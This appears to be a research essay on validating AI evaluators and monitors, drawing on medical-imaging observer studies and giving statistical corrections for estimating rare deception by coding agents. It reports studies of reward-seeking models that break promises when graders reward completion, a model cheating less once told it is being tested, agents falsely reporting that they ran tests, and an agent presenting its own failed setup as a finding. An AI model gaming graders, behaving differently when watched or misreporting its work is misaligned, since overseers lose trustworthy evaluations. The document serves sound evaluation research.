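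The case for an evaluator that outperforms human raters is strongest where an output can be false or dangerous but look fine. An evaluator that reproduces a rater's blind spot will approve the same false proof or hidden flaw, and will do so on far more outputs than the rater could have read. Developers therefore need answers that do not depend on the raters, as imaging scientists have when they use biopsies to show that an algorithm outperforms radiologists. They can get these answers by planting errors in outputs, running programs, or having a computer check proofs.

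The imaging approach already includes observers of both kinds, so the objection does not rule it out. The objection does mean that "validated against human raters" is an incomplete description of an evaluator. The same explanation might need one evaluator to estimate whether users will believe it and another to decide whether it is true. If the first became as hard to fool as the second, it would no longer estimate users' beliefs accurately.

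### When the evaluator shares the system's faults

A CHO and a CT scanner have little in common, so they are unlikely to make the same errors for the same reason. Shared errors may be more likely when neural networks both produce and assess the images. Jha and colleagues advise that an AI-based observer and the AI-based imaging method it evaluates should be "independently designed and validated."

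They also mention AI systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays that had learned to rely on features unrelated to the disease. Without independence, an observer could miss this kind of error. If a denoising network and a neural-network observer both learned from X-rays in which an irrelevant marking happened to accompany disease, the denoising network might preserve the marking and blur the lung, and the observer would still give the images high scores.

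In AI evaluation, the judge may be the same model that wrote the answers, or a close relative of it. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. A judge that misses 10% of wrong answers, and never marks a correct answer wrong, will report 82 correct answers. If half of the model's mistakes come from misunderstandings that the judge shares, the judge will miss those ten and one of the other ten, and report 91.

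A judge could miss faults in real work in the same way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and reports that none met the standard expected of an Epoch employee.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an earlier account of the project, describes the kinds of flaws the models would have had to notice. Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart although it had many examples of Epoch's style, while a designer made a clean one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A judge with the same taste in charts or the same misunderstanding of the experiment would have no reason to mark the work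 down.

Earlier studies have reported that AI judges prefer their own answers, but this is not always favouritism. A strong model often has the better answer and should then prefer it. When its answer is wrong, the model may choose it only because it can't solve the question, and it might have chosen any other wrong answer just as readily.

A controlled comparison can separate favouritism from confusion. Researchers took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and measured how likely it was to vote for its own wrong answer, then replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. If a judge chose its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, only five percentage points would be due to its having written the answer. The researchers found that some of the self-preference reported in earlier work came from judges'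 uncertainty. The earlier figures are therefore unreliable measures of favouritism, although the judges' errors were real whatever caused them.

Self-preference may also depend on how the test presents the work. In experiments on whether code was correct, an AI monitor had an AUC of 0.99 on a fixed set of outputs that it had not just produced. When it judged its own live output, the AUC fell to 0.89. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, d′ fell from about 3.3 to 1.7. A developer who validated the monitor only on the fixed set would have greatly overestimated how well it could supervise itself.

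Using a judge from another developer partly answers this objection. It removes the most direct form of self-preference, but separately built networks can still make similar mistakes, as those in Geirhos and colleagues' photograph study did. The imaging advice also calls for independent validation, which answers the objection more fully. If a developer plants errors in known places, it can see when the judge misses them, whatever the reason.

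### When the system adapts to the evaluator

Developers often use an evaluator's scores to train the AI system being scored, so the system may well change as a result, whereas a scanner does not change because a model observer is scoring its images. Even without any training, choosing outputs by their score makes an evaluator less accurate on the chosen outputs.

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers has a standard deviation of 1, and an evaluator's score equals the quality plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between score and quality is 0.89, which most developers would consider excellent, and for a typical answer the score is as likely to be too high as too low. But if a developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will overstate the answer's quality by about 0.7 on average, because the top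 score tends to go to an answer that is both good and overrated. Training can increase the overstatement by teaching the model to produce whatever the evaluator overrates.

The nearest equivalent in imaging is a denoising network trained to please an observer. Li, Li and Anastasio (2024), in *Investigating the use of signal detection information in supervised learning-based image denoising*, built one for simulated low-dose chest CT. They first trained the network in the usual way, to make noisy images resemble normal-dose ones. They then attached a simple neural-network observer to its output and retrained the last few layers to minimize

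(1 − λ) × image error + λ × detection error.

The weight λ sets how much the observer's success at finding lung nodules counts. In networks with 9 to 15 layers, retraining raised the observer's AUC from 0.55–0.58 to 0.70–0.71. When λ was 0.7 and three layers could change, the root mean squared error rose by about 1%, but when λ was 0.99 it rose by 57%. The images also looked blurrier as λ increased.

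To check whether the network had learned to suit only one observer, Li and colleagues tested its images with several others. They report that all four observers did better as λ rose, so the network had made the nodules easier to detect more generally. The CHO, the one meant to resemble a person, benefited least reliably. Its improvement was large when the investigators trained the network with a Hotelling-type observer and gave detection a high weight, but not significant otherwise. No human readers took part, so it is still unknown whether radiologists would find more nodules.

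The investigators also tested what they call task-shift, where the task changes after training. They trained the network on nodules at a fixed location and then tested it on nodules at random locations. They trained a new observer for the new task, so any drop in performance had to come from the images. Performance was always below that of a network trained on the new task from the start, and the gap widened as the nodule's possible locations covered a larger area. Training on random locations and testing on a fixed one did much less harm. The same happened when the number of possible locations changed between two and four. A lower λ reduced the drop in performance because the network had adapted less to the original task.

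The denoising network adjusted its output to an observer but had no representation of being scored, whereas a language model can have one. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognize because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

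They applied their method of opposing documents to checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders at OpenAI who prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The models broke the promise at these rates:

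| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not make it less honest than usual. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though, according to the same documents, OpenAI's leaders did not. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the usual rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

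The researchers found a similar trend with preferences that have no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional EU law during training. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were just more responsive to any document. However, the trend varied between evaluations, and all the checkpoints come from one training run.

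They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other people had trained to cheat on programming tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Learning to exploit one kind of grader apparently made the model more responsive to graders in general.

A model can also respond to the test itself, whereas an inserted lesion looks the same whether or not a study has been announced. peralice added one line to the start of a staged task, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single environment, so peralice calls the result very tentative. If the result holds up, an evaluator could score every attempt correctly and still misjudge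 how the model behaves when nothing identifies the task as a test.

When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in the prompt, some models recognized a test and chose the users' preference because they expected that answer to score well. Partly to avoid this, their method conveys the grader's preference through training documents, which leaves nothing in the prompt to recognize. The method is a partial reply to the objection because it measures whether a model is following its grader even when its ordinary scores look good. Li and colleagues' use of several observers is another, since an improvement that only the training observer can see is probably of little value. Both checks have to be run after the training they examine. An evaluator that agreed with people about the early o3 checkpoint's outputs would have been tested on a model that took its grader into account far less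 than the later checkpoint did.

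## What should the validation of an AI evaluator contain?

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on model A and is considering replacing model A with a newer model, B. An AI evaluator reads the transcript of each task, which records everything the agent wrote and did, and flags the transcripts in which the agent deceived its user. The developer wants to use these flags to find out whether B deceives users more often than A.

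Imaging practice directly supports most of the steps needed to validate the evaluator for this purpose. The others are inferences from failures in imaging or from problems specific to AI.

| Step | Support from imaging |
|---|---|
| State the context of use | Direct: the FDA asks for it when a model supports a device submission |
| Choose the target: truth, typical rater or expert | Direct for truth and reader performance; inferred for behaviour that people can reasonably classify either way |
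| Draw cases from the intended population, and plant others | Direct: patient images and inserted lesions |
| Measure how much the raters differ | Direct: multi-reader multi-case studies |
| Fix the margin in advance | Direct: equivalence and non-inferiority tests |
| Test on new cases, models and prompts | Direct for cases; inferred for models and prompts |
| Test the difference between the two models | Inferred from the MRI observer that erased most of a difference between two systems |
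| Repeat after a change | Inferred from the weakness of validations carried over to new kinds of image |

### The use and the target

The developer first writes down what the evaluator is for. Here, it will estimate the share of ordinary coding tasks in which each model misleads the user about what it did. The developer will not release B if B's share is more than one percentage point above A's. This statement defines the population, behaviour, comparison and decision. It also excludes other settings from the validation, such as legal work or test environments built to tempt an agent into cheating.

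The target here is whether the agent's final report was actually misleading, not whether a typical user would believe it. The log often settles this, for example when an agent reports that it ran the tests and the log contains no test run. When the log doesn't settle it, the best substitute is the judgment of an expert who has the full log and enough time to read it. A quick reading is not enough, as peralice found after at first believing Fable 5.2's account of its own solutions.

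Some cases will remain arguable, such as a report that leaves out a failed test the agent later fixed. Raters can mark these "maybe," as Guerdan and colleagues recommend, and the developer decides before seeing any results whether a "maybe" counts as deception.

### Ordinary cases and planted ones

The main sample should be a random selection of real user tasks, and both models should attempt every task in it. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, calls random selection "not optional" because the methods for correcting an evaluator's errors depend on it. Because the comparison is paired, experts have to label both models' transcripts for each task. They should not know which model produced a transcript or whether the evaluator flagged it.

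If 1% of ordinary transcripts are deceptive, experts would have to read about 10,000 to find 100 examples. Planting deceptive examples takes much less work. The developer can edit an agent's final report so that it contradicts the log, or instruct a model to hide a mistake. If the evaluator catches 90 of 100 planted cases, its sensitivity (the share of deceptive transcripts it flags) is 90%, with a margin of error of about six points.

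Planted deception may be easier to spot than natural deception, so the planted cases should range from blatant to subtle, and the developer should check whether the evaluator also catches the natural cases that experts find. The developer must exclude planted cases from the sample used to estimate how often the models deceive, because they would inflate the estimate.

### How much the experts differ

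Small human errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an expert catches every deceptive transcript but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 1% of transcripts are deceptive, the expert will report a rate of about 2%.

A second expert should read every transcript that the first marks as deceptive, and a random share of the rest to estimate how many deceptive ones the first missed. If the two make false accusations independently, they will both accuse the agent in only one honest transcript in 10,000. In practice they will share some misunderstandings, so the figure will be higher. The developer also needs enough experts, with enough transcripts in common, to estimate how much the result depends on who reads them.

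Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough to test whether a judge could replace one member of a panel. But 100 random transcripts would contain only about one case of deception, which is far too few for this test. Omar and colleagues also suggest running the test separately within groups of raters, which would be useful if, for example, security engineers and ordinary programmers use different thresholds.

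### The margin

The release decision depends on a difference of one percentage point, so an error of that size could reverse it. A reasonable margin for the estimated difference between B and A is half a point.

Requiring high agreement with the experts would not be an adequate substitute, because an evaluator that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of these transcripts. More generally, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if an evaluator agrees with the truth on a share r of cases, its average score can be wrong by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees that two models are ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is ten percentage points at 95% agreement.

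### New cases, models and prompts

The developer will probably try several prompts for the evaluator and keep the one that works best. The transcripts used to choose the prompt need to be separate from those in the final test, just as a model observer needs new test images. Arawjo applies this rule even to informal changes, such as rewording the prompt after reading a few disagreements.

In this case the developer probably adjusted the evaluator on transcripts from model A and now wants it to judge model B. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They used three training methods to train three open models as judges on answers from older, weaker models, then had the judges compare answers from newer, stronger ones. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across all nine combinations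 of model and method. Training on the newer answers instead recovered some accuracy in every case. The judges also did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training.

An evaluator that the developer has only prompted may lose less, since nobody has fitted its weights to the older answers. But the result is still a good reason to reserve at least one model and several whole types of task for the final test. New transcripts of familiar tasks would not show whether the evaluator has learned one model's habits.

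### From flags to a rate

Suppose the final test gives a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity (the share of honest transcripts left unflagged) of 0.95. If the true rate of deception is 1%, 100 of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive, and the evaluator flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest ones, or 495. That makes 585 flagged transcripts, or 5.85% of the total, of which only about 15% are deceptive.

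Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here it gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085/0.85, which is the correct 1%.

However, the developer has to know the specificity very precisely. If it is really 0.94, the evaluator flags 6.84% of transcripts, and a developer who still enters 0.95 gets an estimated rate of about 2.2%. If it is really 0.96, the estimate falls slightly below zero. Sensitivity matters much less when the true rate is this low. If it were really 0.80 and the developer entered 0.90, the formula would return about 0.9%.

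To fix the specificity to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the developer needs n honest transcripts such that

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / n) = 0.01,

which gives n ≈ 1,825. Validation studies often check between 30 and 100 items. With 100 honest transcripts, the margin of error on the specificity is about four points, several times the rate of deception itself. Even with 1,825, the corrected rate is uncertain by about 1.2 points in each direction.

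Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between honest and deceptive transcripts. In this case the rule gives about 11 honest transcripts for every deceptive one, so a calibration set with equal numbers of each would waste a lot of expert time.

They also ask when the corrected estimate is better than simply counting the deceptive transcripts in the hand-labeled sample. By their variance formula, it can be much less precise when deception is rare. Suppose experts label a random sample, the developer uses it to estimate the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity, and the evaluator then reads an unlimited number of further transcripts. The corrected rate still has nearly seven times the variance of the simple count. The correction does better when deceptive and non-deceptive transcripts are both common. But on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot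 answers, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a related test for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the rate of deception is below 2%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's two error rates into the estimate. Both methods still need good information about false alarms, so the difficulty with rare behaviour remains.

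### Correcting with a small labeled sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the evaluator only to make them more precise. Experts label a random sample of transcripts, and the evaluator reads both that sample and a much larger set. In its adjustable form, the estimate is

rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the larger set − flag rate in the sample).

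Suppose experts label 1,000 transcripts and find deception in 1.2%. The evaluator flags 6.5% of the same sample but only 5.85% of the larger set, so the sample probably contains a few more deceptive transcripts than usual. With λ at 0.15, the estimate falls from 1.2% to about 1.1%.

The number λ sets how much weight the evaluator gets. The original method fixed it at 1. With the evaluator in this example, that would give an estimate with almost five times the variance of one from the human labels alone, because most flags are false alarms. The best value here is about 0.15. In a large sample, an estimate that uses the best λ is at least as precise as the human count, and a poor evaluator does little harm because it gets little weight.

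The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the evaluator's flags and the truth. With n labels out of N transcripts, Arawjo gives the effective sample size as

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)].

For this evaluator ρ² is 0.13, so labeling 500 of 10,000 transcripts gives about the same precision as 570 labels without the evaluator. However many transcripts it scores, it cannot reduce the labeling by more than about 13%. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and discarding a judge below 0.2. At this rate of deception, the evaluator would need a specificity of about 99% to reach 0.4.

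Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, no unbiased method that labels a random sample can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments on knowledge questions and chatbot answers, the possible saving exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving somewhat.

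The limit is particularly relevant to safety work. The agent is honest in 99% of tasks, while the evaluator is right about only 95% of them. Whenever the evaluator makes mistakes more often than the agent deceives, the developer can expect to save at most half of the labels. If 30% of transcripts were deceptive, the same evaluator would have a ρ² of 0.72, and the number of labels needed could fall by more than a factor of three. A set of tasks designed to provoke deception therefore needs far fewer labels, but its result does not give the rate of deception in ordinary use.

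### Choosing which transcripts to label

The factor-of-two limit assumes that every transcript is equally likely to get a human label. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes newer versions that sample unevenly. These divide the cases into groups, select more cases for labeling where the evaluator's confidence is low, or account for the cost of each human label. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers search results, where people rate single documents but the score is for a whole query. A developer would face a similar mismatch if experts labeled single messages but the decision depended on whole tasks.

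When deception is rare, it is natural to divide the transcripts into flagged and unflagged groups. The experts estimate the rate of deception in each group, and the developer combines the two rates, weighting each by the size of its group. With 1,000 labels, the most efficient plan is to label about 410 flagged transcripts and 590 unflagged ones, which in theory is as precise as labeling 3,700 transcripts chosen at random.

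The paper figure is too optimistic about deception that the evaluator misses. Only about one unflagged transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, so the experts will often find none among 590. Even then, the rate in the unflagged group could be as high as 0.5%, which would add nearly half a percentage point to the overall rate. The developer should read more unflagged transcripts than the formula recommends and calculate the interval with a method that works for very small counts.

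### The difference between the models

Suppose models A and B both deceive in 1% of tasks, but the style of B's reports causes more false alarms, so the evaluator's specificity is 0.95 on A and 0.94 on B. If the developer measures specificity only on A and uses that value to correct both rates, the corrected rates are 1.0% for A and 2.2% for B. The difference exceeds one percentage point, so the developer holds back B even though it deceives no more often than A.

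The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If B deceives in 2% of tasks and the evaluator's specificity on B is 0.96, the same correction produces an estimate of about 0.8%, and the developer releases B as an improvement. In both cases, the evaluator's specificity on each model is within one percentage point of the figure the developer used.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. He compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was better by 4.8 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

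| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Standard correction, shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Standard correction, separate for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the shared correction increased the error and gave a confident but wrong estimate. The judge was poor at this task, especially on Gemma's answers, where sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09. The standard correction divides by this number, so it magnified every mismatch between the two models. For the deception evaluator the number is 0.85, so dividing by it magnifies a mismatch only slightly, but even a small mismatch is large relative to a rate of 1%.

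Fiedler recommends reporting this number for each model, along with the difference between them. These checks are useful warnings, but passing them is not enough. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen. In biology, only the prediction-powered estimate correctly put Gemma ahead, though it exaggerated the lead. The safest design is to label a random sample from each model and correct each with its own labels.

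This is needed even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations, a biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a statistically significant difference between equal conditions about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. For numerical scores, these false positives were most common when agreement was almost perfect, probably because even a small consistent bias becomes significant when the judge has little random error.

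Correction can also recover a difference that a judge's bias has hidden. Arawjo simulated a judge that rewarded long answers. In the simulation, new writing instructions improved the answers by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortened them. On 60 items, the judge's scores showed no difference. Fifteen human labels per condition were enough to correct the estimate to a gain of 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.3. Much smaller samples sufficed than for rare deception because the improvement was large and every item counted towards it.

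For the coding agent, estimating the difference to within half a percentage point would take labels on about 2,650 randomly chosen transcripts per model, even with the evaluator's help. Sampling flagged and unflagged transcripts separately reduces that number. With 400 flagged and 1,100 unflagged transcripts from each model, the margin of error would be about 0.4 points if both models' deception rates are near 1%. Since model B may deceive more often than that, a small pilot study should come first, as it did in the MRI study by Yu and colleagues.

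### After a change

If the developer changes the evaluator's model or prompt, the existing human labels remain useful. The developer can run the new evaluator on the same labeled transcripts and recalculate the correction with little extra work. But a developer who tries ten evaluators on these transcripts and keeps the best has used them as tuning data and needs new labeled transcripts for the final test.

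A change meant to remove a bias needs the same check as any other change. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that instructions which stop a judge from rewarding superficial features may also make it score real but moderate differences as ties. The developer should therefore confirm that the revised evaluator still detects a difference between models where experts have already established one.

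Revalidating the evaluator takes more work after a change in the agent, because the old labels describe the old agent. New labels are needed when the agent has a new model, new tools or a new kind of task. They are also needed after any training that uses the evaluator's flags, since the agent may have learned to deceive in ways that the evaluator doesn't detect.

Small changes can also accumulate unannounced as users bring different tasks. Continually having people label a small random sample guards against this. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) supports the practice with a theorem about ranking models. With real, noisy preferences, reliable inference requires people to keep labeling some of the comparisons. A good judge can reduce that share, and a hypothetical perfect judge would eliminate it.

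### Is this too expensive?

At ten minutes per transcript, experts would need 500 hours to read the 3,000 in the plan above. Few developers will do that for every evaluator they try, and they shouldn't have to. The amount of evidence required should increase with the evaluator's influence on a decision and the harm a wrong decision could do, as in the FDA's approach to computer models.

| Use | Human work | What the developer can conclude |
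|---|---|---|
| Finding transcripts worth reading | 30 planted cases; one person reads 50 flagged and 50 random unflagged transcripts | Which transcripts to read first, and some kinds of deception that occur |
| Comparing versions during development | About 500 transcripts per model, with a second reader for every positive | Whether the rates differ by more than about a point |
| Deciding on a release or making a public safety claim | About 1,500 transcripts per model, several experts, and all eight steps | Whether the rates differ by more than about half a point |

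The sample sizes in the last two rows assume that deception occurs in about 1% of tasks. They would be much smaller for common behaviour, such as flattery that occurs in a third of a chatbot's replies.

The exploratory version takes about 17 hours of reading. It is enough when a person reads every flagged transcript before acting on it, because a false alarm then wastes only ten minutes. It is not enough to establish a rate, because if the reader finds no deception in 50 unflagged transcripts, the true share of deceptive transcripts among all unflagged ones could still be about 6%. Even for this version, the developer should write down the context of use and keep the tuning examples separate, since both take almost no effort.

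The objection is stronger for the release decision, where a small company may not be able to pay for 500 hours of expert reading. It could choose a wider margin, or compare the models on tasks that provoke deception more often and limit its claim to those tasks. It could also publish the evaluator's flag rates without presenting them as rates of deception. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when a judge has poor diagnostics, and the same advice suits a developer with too few labels.
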